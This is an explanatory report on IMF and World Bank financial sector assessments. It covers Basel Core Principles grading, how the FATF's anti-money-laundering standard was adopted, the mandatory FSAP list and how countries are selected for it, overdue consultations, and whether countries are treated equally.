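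Without the declaration, the assessors would probably not have made the microfinance finding. But the central bank also did not adjust its requirements to each bank's risks or require extra capital from the seven banks it considered systemically important. Those failures breach the general criteria, so Uzbekistan might have received the same grade anyway. Still, the footnote creates an awkward incentive, because a country with older, cruder capital rules could in principle do better on this point than one that adopts most of Basel III and announces it.

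An assessment can push a country towards the accords in several ways without grading it against them. The Committee has written parts of its post-2008 reforms into the Core Principles, and it expects some additional criteria to become essential each time it revises the text. It upgraded nine in 2024. If a country has declared adoption, the standards that apply to it can also change between revisions, because references to "applicable" standards mean the latest version in effect. Once assessors find a weakness in capital rules, Basel III is the obvious place to look for a remedy. The IMF's recommendations for Uzbekistan cited numbered paragraphs of the Basel Framework.

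The central bank moved quickly on some of these points. By the time the assessment appeared, it had raised the minimum risk weight for loans to microfinance institutions to 100 percent. It then drew up a program for 2025 to 2028 to align its capital rules with Basel III, according to UzDaily's *Central Bank of Uzbekistan Approves “Roadmap” for Banking Sector Reforms*. Ismailov (2025) reported in *Uzbekistan targets new reform program following IMF and World Bank assessment* that in December 2025 the government set a target of full compliance with all 29 Core Principles in 2026. The target was ambitious, given that the central bank's own program runs two years longer. It also suggests that the government cared about the grades, despite what the Committee says about reading the commentary.

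But Uzbekistan had begun adopting the Basel rules before the assessors arrived, mostly for other reasons. Its central bank began phasing in Basel III's liquidity requirements in 2016. In 2019, five years before the first FSAP team arrived, it assessed itself against the Core Principles and used the results to plan its reforms. The FSAP assessment gave the central bank a more specific list of things to fix, and perhaps a stronger argument to put to the ministries and parliament.

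### How an assessment differs from an audit, an inspection and a peer review

FSAP assessors read the bank supervisor's files to judge whether it could detect a bank in trouble and would act in time. They do not check whether the banks' own accounts give a fair picture of their finances, as an auditor would.

Some supervisors also rely on audit firms to check whether banks obey the rules, and assessors may criticise this. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) concludes that the Swiss supervisor relies heavily on such audits, which cannot replace its own work inside banks. Switzerland sits on the Basel Committee, so even countries that help write the rules can face this level of criticism.

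A national supervisor inspects banks and has legal powers to demand records and impose penalties. FSAP assessors have no such powers. In Uzbekistan, they reviewed the supervisor's inspections and found that 80 percent finished within an internal limit of 30 days, which could be too short to study a large number of corporate loans. They suggested 60 to 90 days.

Peer review comes closest to an FSAP. Regional groups of supervisors can review one another using the same Core Principles and grading method. The main difference is that the assessors in a peer review are officials from other countries in the group, and the country they assess may later assess theirs. An FSAP team works for the IMF and the World Bank and reports to their boards. This gives the team some distance from the supervisor, but the supervisor doesn't get to assess the team in return.

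### Fewer grades since 2014

Detailed assessments take a lot of staff time, and many countries had already been through one. After its 2014 review of the FSAP, the IMF began using focused reviews more often. In a focused review, the team uses the standard as a reference but examines only selected topics and writes a technical note without grades. Oura and colleagues found that the average FSAP in 2015–2019 produced fewer detailed assessment reports and more technical notes than in 2009–2014.

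Singapore is their example of how this can work well. In 2013 a full assessment found its regulation and supervision "among the best globally". The IMF would have learned little by repeating it in full six years later, so the 2019 team concentrated on Singapore's financial links with other countries and on new financial technology. The IMF's *Austria* (2026) is narrower still on bank supervision. It uses the revised Core Principles but covers only Austria's smaller banks, because the IMF had assessed the euro area as a whole the year before.

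Focused reviews give a team time to look closely at subjects that grading handles badly, such as investment funds or how losses would spread between banks and insurers. The IMF added such topics without a large rise in the program's cost.

Assessments without grades are harder to compare and put less pressure on governments. Oura and colleagues themselves credit graded assessments with giving the fullest picture of a country's rules and a strong incentive to improve them. In their survey, 60 percent of national authorities counted the standardised, principle-by-principle assessment among the most useful parts of an FSAP. Without grades, it is harder for a supervisor to show its parliament that a weakness is serious, or for outsiders to see whether anything has changed since the last visit. The choice of topics also matters more, because staff and the government agree on the scope, and a weak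 area that neither picks may go unexamined for years.

The IMF has tried to limit that risk. The 2021 background paper recommends a full assessment for banks and insurers at least every ten years, and sooner if the standard or the country's system of supervision has changed substantially. The 2024 revision of the Core Principles was such a change. IMF staff expected Basel Committee members to ask for grades in their next FSAPs as part of their commitment to implement the new text. Countries outside the Committee have more freedom to choose a review without grades.

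## How the IMF and World Bank took on the FATF's rules against money laundering

When the IMF and World Bank Boards recognised their first list of standards in early 2001, they left out money laundering, and they added it almost two years later. The FATF already had 40 Recommendations, under which governments should make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and share evidence with foreign investigators. In October 2001 it adopted eight Special Recommendations on the financing of terrorism, and officials began to call the combined text the "40+8".

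A universal institution's board can set conditions for endorsing a text, even though it cannot rewrite the text itself. The FATF case is the clearest example of what a board can get in return for its endorsement, because the IMF and World Bank Boards both set conditions before they agreed.

### Why the Boards hesitated

In April 2001 the IMF's directors agreed that the Fund should help combat money laundering, but wanted its role "strictly confined to its core areas of competence". They ruled out a role in law enforcement, as did the directors of the World Bank, whose Articles of Agreement forbid it to interfere in its members' politics.

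After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMF's directors extended the work to terrorist financing. On 17 November the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and central bank governors who guide the IMF, endorsed an action plan for the IMF to work with the FATF on a global standard and apply it on a "uniform, cooperative, and voluntary basis".

This wording was awkward for the FATF, which since 2000 had been publishing a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories" and considered only non-members for it. In June 2002, staff explained in the IMF and World Bank's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism (AML/CFT)* (2002) why this process broke the rules for ROSCs. The FATF judged non-members by different criteria than members and did not ask them whether they wanted to take part. It labelled them cooperative or non-cooperative, in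 effect a pass or a fail, and could recommend sanctions against those that failed. They had no right to publish a reply alongside the verdict. Staff warned that some governments might not accept the FATF as an assessor because of the list and its small membership.

An agreement with the IMF and World Bank could help the FATF reach more countries. Its regional bodies already included many countries that were not FATF members, but in July 2002, 73 of the two institutions' 183 members still belonged to neither the FATF nor a regional body.

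### The conditions of July 2002

The IMF's Board agreed on 26 July 2002 to add the 40+8 to its list of standards if the FATF met certain conditions, and the World Bank's Board followed on 6 August. Staff had set out four conditions in a second paper, the IMF and World Bank's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism (AML/CFT)* (2002) of July:

1. The FATF's secretariat would complete a single methodology for assessing countries, in consultation with IMF and World Bank staff.
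2. The FATF would endorse this methodology both for its own evaluations and for those of the IMF and World Bank.
3. The FATF would carry out its evaluations in line with the ROSC process, which gives governments a right of reply.
4. The FATF would not start another round of its list, at least during a twelve-month pilot.

The FATF had already signalled that it could accept the fourth condition. In June its president-elect, Jochen Sanio, told the IMF's Board that the FATF had "no plans, at present, to undertake a further round". The FATF was offering to pause its list on the understanding that the IMF and World Bank, both much larger institutions, would adopt the methodology and start a program of assessing countries against the FATF's text.

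According to the IMF and World Bank's *Twelve-Month Pilot Program of Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2003), the FATF accepted the conditions in October 2002 and the pilot began on the 15th. The IMF's Board gave its formal endorsement on 15 November without a meeting, under a procedure that lets a decision pass if no director objects by a deadline.

IMF and World Bank staff had drafted the part of the methodology on laws, institutions and financial supervisors, and a FATF working group the part on police, prosecutors and courts. At the directors' request, staff added an instruction to consider each country's stage of development. Assessors had to answer the same three questions about each of three kinds of activity. The table shows who answered them when the IMF or World Bank led an assessment.

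| Question | Banks, insurers and securities firms | Other financial businesses, such as money transmitters | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules adequate? | Staff | Staff | Staff |
| Can the authorities apply them? | Staff | Staff if the sector matters to the economy; otherwise an independent expert | Independent expert |
| Do they apply them effectively? | Staff | Staff if the sector matters to the economy; otherwise an independent expert | Independent expert |

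This division kept IMF and World Bank staff out of law enforcement. Members of the FATF and its regional bodies supplied and paid for most of the independent experts, whose findings appeared in italics to distinguish them from the staff's.

### What the pilot found

The pilot produced 41 assessments for review. The IMF carried out 20 alone, the World Bank 6, and the two together 7. The FATF and its regional bodies, which started late, did the other 8. Of the 33 that the IMF and World Bank led, 13 were part of a separate IMF program for offshore financial centres, such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands.

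The IMF and World Bank's *Twelve-Month Pilot Program of Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2004) reported results that differed sharply by income. In the 18 high-income jurisdictions, almost 90 percent of grades were compliant or largely compliant. The 18 middle-income jurisdictions also did fairly well, but were more often graded largely compliant because their laws had gaps or the authorities did not yet apply them fully. Compliance was generally weak in the low-income group, where supervisors often lacked staff and money. That group contained only Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Kenya, Mozambique and Tanzania, too few to say much about poor countries in general.

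Jurisdictions did worst on the new rules against terrorist financing. Of the 40 jurisdictions that assessors graded, 17 got one of the two lowest grades because they had not properly criminalized terrorist financing. The rules were barely a year old when the pilot began, and many parliaments had not yet passed the necessary laws.

Staff judged the reports generally good and found no significant difference in quality between their own and the FATF's. But they were reviewing their own program, and they postponed a full review of quality because the regional bodies had finished only five assessments. The independent experts caused the most trouble. Missions often did not find them until late, especially for low-income countries, and the quality of their work varied. For three assessments of developing countries, staff could not find anyone to review what the expert had written.

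The FATF kept its promise not to start a new round of listing, but it had not promised to abolish the existing list, and banks and supervisors continued to use it. One of the 40 Recommendations requires banks to take special care with business from countries that apply the standard poorly. Assessors in the pilot criticised some supervisors for not giving banks enough information about such countries, including the names on the FATF's list. The pilot therefore gave some support to a list that, according to IMF and World Bank staff, broke the two institutions' principles.

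### Whether the IMF should judge police and prosecutors

In June 2003, during the pilot, the FATF revised its 40 Recommendations and extended them to casinos, lawyers, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and several other types of business. The FATF's president then proposed that the IMF and World Bank assess countries against the whole standard, including the parts the two institutions had left to independent experts.

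Staff gave the Boards three options. They could keep the independent experts, with better outside funding. They could take full responsibility and ask donors to pay for the extra experts. Or they could take full responsibility and pay for everything themselves. Staff estimated that this last option would add about $7.4 million a year in direct costs, including technical assistance.

The choice reopened the question of whether money laundering fell within the IMF's mandate. The legal objection was that the IMF may not exercise a member's sovereign powers, such as the power to arrest people or close banks. Staff replied, convincingly, that it could still assess how well a government used those powers, as it already did with bank supervision. None of the pilot assessments had required staff to get involved in an individual criminal case.

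Assessors also had a practical reason to look beyond the laws. One independent expert studied a country that had all the parts of a system against money laundering, including a competent financial intelligence unit (the agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions), but found no prosecutions, convictions or recovered assets. An assessor who looked only at the law and the supervisors would have missed the main problem.

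None of this makes money laundering a macroeconomic matter. During the pilot, staff considered a sector macroeconomically relevant if it was large enough to affect the country's economy. Informal money transfer systems failed this test in most jurisdictions, so assessors graded them in only about a quarter of cases. Dealers in precious stones would probably fail it in most countries too. IMF staff warned that full assessments would take the institution away from its core expertise. They pointed out that it did not systematically assess criminal enforcement even in tax administration, which was much closer to its usual work. They also expected launderers to move to less regulated businesses, and the standard to expand to cover those businesses.

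The macroeconomic case is stronger for a country's financial system as a whole. If foreign banks distrust the controls at a country's banks and stop dealing with them, the country may lose trade and money sent home by migrants. By 2005, staff reported that countries were growing more interested in the FATF standard partly because their banks had trouble keeping relationships with foreign banks. But some of that damage comes from how foreign banks respond to the standard, rather than from money laundering itself.

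On 24 March 2004 the IMF's Board endorsed the revised Recommendations and made the assessments a regular part of the IMF's work. A majority of the Board chose the third option and agreed that assessing a country's capacity to apply these laws was part of the IMF's core mandate (IMF 2004). "Many" directors preferred to keep the old limits, fearing that involvement in law enforcement issues would damage the IMF's cooperative relations with its members and weaken members' support for the work. Some wanted a cap on spending, and directors in general insisted that the new work not crowd out other essential activities, including technical assistance.

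Some directors also objected that the FATF had left itself free to resume its list. They said the IMF would have to reconsider working with the FATF if it did. The FATF's president had written in February that there were no plans for another round "at present", but that members could still act against countries that did not apply the Recommendations well enough. Staff considered this enough to recommend continuing the collaboration.

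The IMF's public summary did not name the directors, so it is unclear how many of these objections came from developing countries. Those countries had obvious reasons to object, since few of them were FATF members and the FATF listed only non-members. In response to the other objections, staff could point to the instruction to consider a country's stage of development, the record of staying out of individual cases during the pilot, and another review after three years.

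### What each side gained

The IMF and World Bank greatly extended the FATF's reach. The FATF had 33 members in April 2004, according to a joint press release from the two institutions (IMF 2004). Between 2002 and August 2005, 92 countries underwent an assessment, and the IMF and World Bank carried out 58 of them. Some of this reach came through the FATF's own network, because the two institutions trained assessors for its regional bodies and helped to set up new ones, including one in West Africa.

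The IMF and World Bank had much less control over the text. Their staff took part in the FATF group that revised the methodology, and several members of the Boards sent comments, but the FATF's members adopted the final version. In October 2004 the FATF added a ninth Special Recommendation, on cash that people carry across borders. By the end of August 2005, staff were already describing the amended text as the current basis for assessments. The IMF's Board did not endorse the addition until September, according to the BFSB's *AML/CFT Standards* (2005), a notice from a financial trade body in the Bahamas.

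The revision had large effects on countries' results. The IMF and World Bank's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2005) compares the pilot with 18 assessments under the revised standard. The share of grades that were compliant or largely compliant fell from 62 to 45 percent overall, and from 58 to 28 percent for reporting suspicious transactions. The methodology had grown from about 120 criteria to more than 250, and countries had little time to adjust. The second group was also poorer, with 6 low-income countries out of 18, compared with 5 out of 41 in the pilot. The fall is therefore not evidence that countries had become more careless about money laundering.

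The high- and middle-income countries in the second group at least had a basic system. The low-income countries still lacked much of the core legislation, and most had started work only after 2001. Assessors also disagreed about how to apply the new methodology, such as how to combine the results for banks, insurers and securities firms into one grade. A panel of experts was still reviewing the quality of the earlier reports. Each assessment now cost more than twice as much as one against the Basel Core Principles.

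In return for their endorsement, the IMF and World Bank won changes in procedure. The FATF agreed to assess members and non-members with the same methodology, and its reports followed a format that gave the assessed country a right of reply. The institutions also agreed to accept each other's assessments, so governments did not have to go through the same exercise twice. These changes were valuable to small countries that the FATF might previously have judged by separate criteria.

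It is harder to show that the IMF and World Bank changed the substance of the FATF's rules. The best evidence is the 2002 methodology, which determined in detail what counted as compliance. IMF and World Bank staff drafted much of it. It included criteria on financial intelligence units that went beyond the Recommendations, and the FATF strengthened its own requirements for these units in 2003. The staff may have influenced that change, but the FATF might have made it anyway. The Boards also dropped their April 2001 limit on law enforcement work after almost three years, as the FATF had proposed. On the whole, the two institutions adapted their work to the FATF's text far more than they changed that text.

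### Money laundering in the IMF's work today

The IMF's directors no longer seem to doubt that the IMF should work on money laundering. When they last reviewed its strategy against money laundering and terrorist financing, on 20 November 2023, they called addressing these risks "integral to the Fund's mandate", according to the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up*. In a blog post, the IMF promised to use its strength as a "macroeconomic institution with global reach" to help members assess the impact of financial crime. Its Board reviews the strategy every five years, according to the IMF's *Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism (AML/CFT)*.

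In mid-2026 the IMF replaced its 2012 staff instructions with the *Guidance Note for Addressing Anti-Money Laundering/Combating the Financing of Terrorism Issues* (2026). The note covers Article IV consultations, FSAPs and lending, where measures against money laundering can become loan conditions. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, welcomed the note. The group thinks governments tend to do the bare minimum to avoid a blacklist or a poor rating, and that the note could help persuade finance ministries to take money laundering more seriously.

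Recent cases show how far the work has spread. The IMF's FSAP report *Angola* (2026) covers money laundering as well as bad loans and the close ties between banks and the state. After a visit in June and July 2025, the IMF also assessed Austria, a FATF member, against all 40 Recommendations and examined how effective its anti-money-laundering system was.

*IMF presses Philippines on bank secrecy reforms to combat dirty money flows* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the IMF urged the Philippines to improve how it identifies and prosecutes terrorist financing and to build its capacity to investigate cases involving crypto-assets. *IMF urges Pakistan to strengthen oversight of precious metals dealers* (Nizami, 2025) describes an IMF report released that month on Pakistan, where the government was giving priority to supervising estate agents and dealers in precious stones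 and metals. In 2001 the IMF's directors had wanted to keep it out of law enforcement altogether. It now advises governments on how to prosecute, though it still has no power to prosecute anyone itself.

The FATF's pause in listing countries did not last either. Its current grey list is fairer than the old one in one important respect, because it has included FATF members such as Turkey and South Africa. Countries do not choose to be on it, yet the IMF has continued to work with the FATF. The 2026 catalog of the IMF's *AML/CFT Trust Fund*, which pays for technical assistance, includes help for countries that want to avoid being listed.

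## Voluntary and mandatory assessment

In 2001, when ministers asked the IMF to apply the FATF's rules on a voluntary basis, the FSAP was also voluntary. On 21 September 2010, the IMF's Board made the FSAP mandatory for 25 jurisdictions with large and well-connected financial systems.

The IMF calls an assessment mandatory if membership obliges a country to take part, and voluntary if it does not. The terms refer only to this obligation. A government may come under heavy pressure to volunteer, and may suffer very little for refusing a mandatory assessment.

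A government that is running out of foreign currency and expects to ask the IMF for a loan within the year may request an FSAP because it thinks that not requesting one would look bad. The assessment is still voluntary, even if the government feels it has little choice. Such cases are quite likely because of how the IMF and World Bank rank requests. Their criteria include financial or external weakness and a major reform program that might benefit from an assessment. In a survey that Oura and colleagues reported, 97 percent of national authorities called the first criterion relevant and 93 percent the second. Countries that meet both are often the ones that borrow. If the IMF made the assessment a condition of the loan, the loan agreement, not IMF membership, would oblige the government to undergo it.

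Promises to other governments also put pressure on countries to be assessed. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not on the IMF's compulsory list before 2021, but as G20 members they had committed to an FSAP every five years, and they kept that commitment. The IMF counted these assessments as voluntary.

Most assessments are still voluntary. Between the 2014 review of the program and the end of 2020, the IMF completed 71 assessments, of which 39 were voluntary. The members that had never been assessed by then held only 0.3 percent of the world's financial assets.

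### The decision of 21 September 2010

In 2000, IMF staff expected every country to choose to take part eventually. By 2006, the Independent Evaluation Office was warning that a voluntary program raised problems for surveillance because the IMF could not count on examining the countries that mattered most, and the 2008 crisis strengthened this concern.

The Board based its decision on duties that members had already accepted, without amending the treaty. Under Article IV, each member must work with the IMF and other members to promote a stable system of exchange rates, and must consult with the IMF so that it can oversee that system. A banking collapse in a major financial center can cause sharp exchange rate movements and damage other countries. The IMF therefore has to judge whether members with such centers run their financial policies well, and stability assessments are one of its main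 tools for this. According to the amended text, which Oura and colleagues reproduce, the decision "does not impose new obligations on members".

That is true in a narrow sense, because members already had to discuss financial policy in their Article IV consultations. But until September 2010 any government could decline an FSAP without breaching an obligation, and afterwards the 25 could not. The Board could turn a general duty into a specific one by an ordinary vote only because the treaty already contained a duty to consult broad enough to cover banks. An institution whose treaty has no such clause could not make assessments mandatory in this way.

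A listed member "shall engage" in a stability assessment, which means consulting the IMF and making its officials available to the team. The compulsory content follows the FSAP's three pillars, and where relevant the team also examines how the member's policies could harm other countries. However, each assessment is only "expected" to reach the Board by its deadline.

The rest is optional:

- The team must evaluate how effective supervision is, but the government can decline to have it graded against the Basel Core Principles or any other standard.
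- The World Bank's work on financial development falls outside the decision.
- Since 2004 the IMF has presumed that governments will agree to publish the main report, but they may still refuse.

A listed country must therefore let other governments' directors on the IMF's Board see the findings, but it can keep them from its own voters and from investors.

Twelve of the first 25 jurisdictions were in Western Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Austria, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The others were the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil in the Americas; China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore in Asia; and Australia, Russia and Turkey. Only Austria and Ireland had no seat on the Basel Committee, so the requirement applied almost entirely to jurisdictions that helped write the rules for banks. The graded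 assessment, the part of an FSAP that spreads those rules most directly, stayed voluntary for everyone. The Board's decision, which was meant to stop crises from spreading, therefore did little to promote the standards.

The IMF's *Review of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2014) calls the decision a landmark, but acknowledges that carrying it out with limited resources affected the availability of FSAPs to countries that were not on the list.

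### How the IMF selects countries

In 2010 staff ranked 191 jurisdictions, using data for 2008. They combined an index of each financial sector's size with an index of its links to other countries. Size was considered relative to both the country's own economy and the world as a whole. Staff considered a third criterion, whether other countries could provide the same services if a financial sector failed, but dropped it because it was hard to measure and they doubted it was meaningful for an entire sector. The United Kingdom came first. The United States had the largest financial sector but ranked third because it had relatively fewer cross-border connections. Together the top 25 made up almost 90 percent of the global financial system.

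An index of this kind counts a country's links but pays little attention to where they lead. After the debt crisis in Europe, the Board wanted a method that traced how a shock could travel from one country to the next. In December 2013 it adopted one based on clique percolation, a technique for finding the densely connected center of a network. It works as follows:

1. Staff map four networks: cross-border bank claims, holdings of debt securities, holdings of shares, and the correlation between stock market returns.
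2. In each network they discard every link weaker than a cut-off.
3. They look for cliques, groups in which every jurisdiction still has a link to every other. All the jurisdictions in such groups form the core of that network.
4. A jurisdiction goes on the list if it is in the core of at least one network.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the cut-off. Five countries, A to E, have the bank claims below, and a clique needs at least three members. The IMF used both cut-offs for bank claims in 2021.

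| Link | Strength (percent) | Survives a cut-off of 1.75? | Survives a cut-off of 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A–C | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B–C | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| A–E | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A–D | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| B–D | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| B–E | 0.4 | No | No |
| C–D, C–E, D–E | 0.3 each | No | No |

At 1.75 percent, A, B and C are all linked to one another and form the core, while D has no links left. At 0.85 percent, D keeps its links to A and B, so A, B and D form a second clique and the core grows to four countries, although nothing about D's banks has changed. E stays out of the core both times, even though its link to A is stronger than either of D's, because a shock in E would reach the others only through A. E could still get onto the list through one of the other three networks.

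In 2021, the two cut-offs were 1.50 and 0.60 percent for debt securities and shares, and 3.00 and 2.10 percent for stock market correlations. The higher set produced a list of 32 jurisdictions, and the lower set added 15 more.

The cut-off reflects what staff describe as a level of "risk tolerance" and does not follow from the mathematics. In 2021 they wanted to keep the group with the most frequent assessments at about 30. They also averaged five years of data instead of using the latest year, and stopped weighting links by exposure to derivatives, a method that had favored financial centers over emerging economies.

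The method measures how much damage a crisis in a country could do abroad, but not how likely the crisis is. Staff considered selecting countries by current risk as well, but rejected the idea because an FSAP takes too long to prepare, the list would change too often, and publicly announcing that a country was at high risk might itself frighten investors. This is sensible, but a small country heading for a banking crisis therefore has no duty to accept an assessment.

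### From 25 to 47 jurisdictions

| Year | Total | How often | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25 | Every five years | First list |
| 2013 | 29 | Every five years | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland join |
| 2021 | 47 | 32 every five years | Greece, Indonesia, Portugal and Saudi Arabia join |
| | | 15 every ten years | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Malaysia, New Zealand, Peru, the Philippines, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates join; Poland moves here from the five-year group |

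The IMF has published two versions of the 2021 split. Oura and colleagues give 32 and 15 jurisdictions and name each one. The IMF's web page *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* gives 33 and 15, which add up to 48, but states a total of 47. The named list does add up to 47, so 32 is almost certainly right. Counting the euro area separately would explain the 33, but not the web page's total.

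Twenty of the 47 have no seat on the Basel Committee, compared with 2 of the original 25. Mandatory assessment now reaches countries such as Peru and Thailand, which belong to neither the Basel Committee nor the FATF. But 13 of the 18 newcomers were already having regular FSAPs before the Board made them compulsory. The other five, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovakia and the United Arab Emirates, had gone more than ten years without one. Staff expected the longer list to require only one and a half extra employees a year.

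Euro area countries have handed much of their bank supervision to the European Central Bank, which has no obligations under the IMF's treaty because only countries can join the IMF. The IMF holds that each country remains responsible for policies it has delegated and must make sure that the IMF can examine them. In 2021, IMF directors agreed to add a regular assessment of the euro area's own institutions to those of the individual countries.

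### What happens when a member is late

The 2010 decision contains no penalty for lateness, and the main consequence is publicity. Under a 2012 Board decision, the IMF publishes a list of members whose Article IV consultation or mandatory stability assessment is more than 18 months overdue (IMF 2025). The table shows the longest delays on the August 2025 list, all for Article IV consultations.

| Member | Last consultation completed | Months late | Main reason given |
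|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | September 2004 | 223 | Political or security situation |
| Syria | February 2010 | 158 | Political or security situation |
| Yemen | September 2014 | 95 | Political or security situation |
| Iran | March 2018 | 61 | Authorities' request |
| Belarus | January 2019 | 52 | Miscellaneous |
| Eritrea | July 2019 | 45 | Miscellaneous |
| Russia | February 2021 | 39 | Miscellaneous |

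Some of these figures understate the delay because the IMF leaves out 12 months for members that were already late when the pandemic began. Venezuela's true delay was about 235 months. Although the consultation is compulsory, Iran's government had put it off for just over six years by July 2025, mainly by requesting postponements.

Members do come off the list, as Yemen did when its consultation reached the Board on 31 March 2026, according to the IMF calendar, more than eleven years after the previous one.

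Mandatory stability assessments have a better record. In June 2024 the IMF reported that none was more than 18 months late, but its deadlines allow long gaps. For a country on the five-year cycle, the deadline is the due date of the first Article IV consultation after the fifth anniversary of its last assessment, which can be up to a year later. The IMF publishes the country's name only if the assessment is more than 18 months overdue. A country could therefore go about seven and a half years between assessments without being named.

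Publicity does not seem to hurt a government much when it wants money from the IMF. The IMF added Argentina to the list for a consultation that was more than 18 months overdue at the end of 2025, and so had been due by mid-2024. In April 2025 the Board nevertheless approved a $20 billion loan to Argentina and released $12 billion of it immediately. The Office of the Nordic-Baltic Constituency's *Views and Positions on Policy Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (2026) records that the eight countries it represents agreed only reluctantly, citing the size and speed of the lending rather than the missing consultation. However, the IMF reviews a borrower's economy before each payment, so it did not lack information about Argentina.

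Making assessments mandatory has some effect, but it is hard to say how much. Countries on the list may take part because they must, because they do not want to be named alongside Venezuela and Syria, or because they find the assessments useful. Thirteen countries added in 2021 were already having FSAPs, which suggests that the last reason matters a lot. The governments that stay on the list for years have fallen out with the IMF or lost control of their territory.

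### The reviews of 2026

The IMF set out to review both the FSAP and its surveillance as a whole in 2026. The second review, the Comprehensive Surveillance Review, covers the Article IV consultations and sets priorities for the next five years. In February the Nordic-Baltic office expected the Board to finish both reviews by the end of the year. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program* (2026) scheduled them for the financial year that began in May. The Bretton Woods Committee's newsletter, *New from BWC*, said that the surveillance review was due before the IMF's annual meetings in October and that it followed criticism from the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder.

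Christian Mumssen, the IMF's director of strategy, described the direction of both reviews in a speech the IMF (2026) published in July. He did not report a Board decision on either, and it is unclear whether the Board has made one since.

Mumssen promised that the FSAP would warn of trouble earlier and look more closely at technology, cyberattacks, and links between banks and other financial firms such as investment funds. The IMF also wants the findings to play a larger part in its regular talks with governments. The findings could be used more, since references to an FSAP in Article IV reports rise sharply in the year of the assessment and fall just as sharply the year after, partly because the risk analysis goes out of date.

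The surveillance review concerns what the IMF should discuss with its members. Mumssen wanted country reports to use scenarios more and tailor their advice more closely to each country. According to the work program, the IMF will also set out principles for engaging in "non-traditional areas". The Nordic-Baltic countries want the IMF to keep taking up a subject only if it matters to a country's economic stability. Mühleisen, in *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice*, argued that the IMF already has the tools it needs and should focus on turning its analysis into concrete messages that reach its major shareholders.

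None of these aims would make grading or publication compulsory, or introduce a penalty for delay. But the list of 47 could change, because the Board is supposed to re-examine the selection method each time it reviews the 2010 decision. Those reviews are supposed to happen at least every five years, but almost seven and a half years passed between the updates of December 2013 and May 2021, and a few directors remarked on the requirement at the later one. Under the five-year limit, the next review was due by May 2026.

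## Equal treatment: who is assessed, and how closely

Until September 2010, governments could decline an FSAP even if their banks could do damage all over the world, and several did. Countries outside the Basel Committee had reason to find this unfair. They gave assessors access to their records and were judged by rules other governments had written, while the United States, which had helped write those rules, had never had an FSAP.

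Equal treatment can refer to coverage, depth or consequences. Coverage is equal if every country is equally likely to be assessed. Depth is equal if assessors examine every country equally closely and report on it equally candidly. Consequences are equal if the same bad finding harms every government equally. The IMF has considerable control over coverage and depth, but much less over consequences.

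### The countries that stayed out

Goldsbrough's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2006), an evaluation for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the program had not assessed 20 to 25 percent of systemically important countries in its first six years. These included the United States, China, Venezuela and most of the emerging economies of Southeast Asia. A parallel review, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2006), put the share at 20 to 30 percent and also named Turkey. About a third of the countries whose financial systems showed signs of weakness had not been assessed either.

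The main obstacle was the governments' reluctance. IMF staff said they could fit in an important country at short notice by postponing others, and Goldsbrough found that they had done so for France and the United Kingdom.

The IMF also seems to have become less willing to press reluctant governments. Under its guidelines, departments were to rank countries by priority regardless of whether their governments were willing, partly because a high ranking was supposed to encourage those governments. But the share of important countries that received the top ranking fell between the 2002 and 2005 fiscal years, and some departments appeared to be accepting governments' reluctance. For three years running, the IMF's departments gave Turkey and Malaysia the top ranking while their World Bank counterparts gave them the lowest or none, and the two countries stayed off the joint list. In some cases,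 staff feared that putting a country forward would disturb the wider relationship with its government.

According to Goldsbrough, many other governments were reluctant to request a follow-up assessment until all the major economies had been through a first one. As a result, the IMF's information on countries that had volunteered earlier was also going out of date.

Many low-income countries had not been assessed either. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that 36 percent of them had been, compared with 55 to 59 percent of countries in each of the three richer groups. Coverage was 35 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and only 8 percent in developing East Asia and the Pacific. The evaluators attributed this partly to the priority given to systemically important countries and partly to the program being voluntary. High-income countries were about as likely as middle-income ones to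 have been assessed, but the country with the largest financial system had not been, so the complaint that the IMF examined the poor and spared the rich was only partly right.

### The United States and China

IMF teams visited the United States in October and November 2009 and in February and March 2010, according to the IMF's *United States Financial System Stability Assessment* (2010). The IMF's *U.S. Banks Stronger, Still Need More Capital* (2010) announced the results on 30 July 2010. By then, more than three quarters of the IMF's 187 members had volunteered for an assessment.

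The crisis that began with American home loans in 2007 had made it hard for the United States to keep refusing an assessment, and the G20 governments had promised one another to take part. The assessment was still voluntary because the Board's decision came two months later.

The IMF's *United States* (2010), the assessors' report on bank supervision, identified three main weaknesses. There were so many supervisory agencies that coordinating them was a heavy burden. Legislation discouraged the agencies from supervising banking groups as a whole. And supervisors had not made banks monitor and manage their risks properly.

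An FSAP a few years earlier could have found the first two weaknesses. The overlapping agencies were decades old, and the law that limited their power to gather information across a banking group dated from 1999, the year the FSAP began. The third would have been harder to find, because much of the evidence came from the crisis. Even the 2010 grades did not cover mortgage brokers, non-bank mortgage lenders or the government-sponsored mortgage companies, because the Basel Core Principles apply only to bank supervision.

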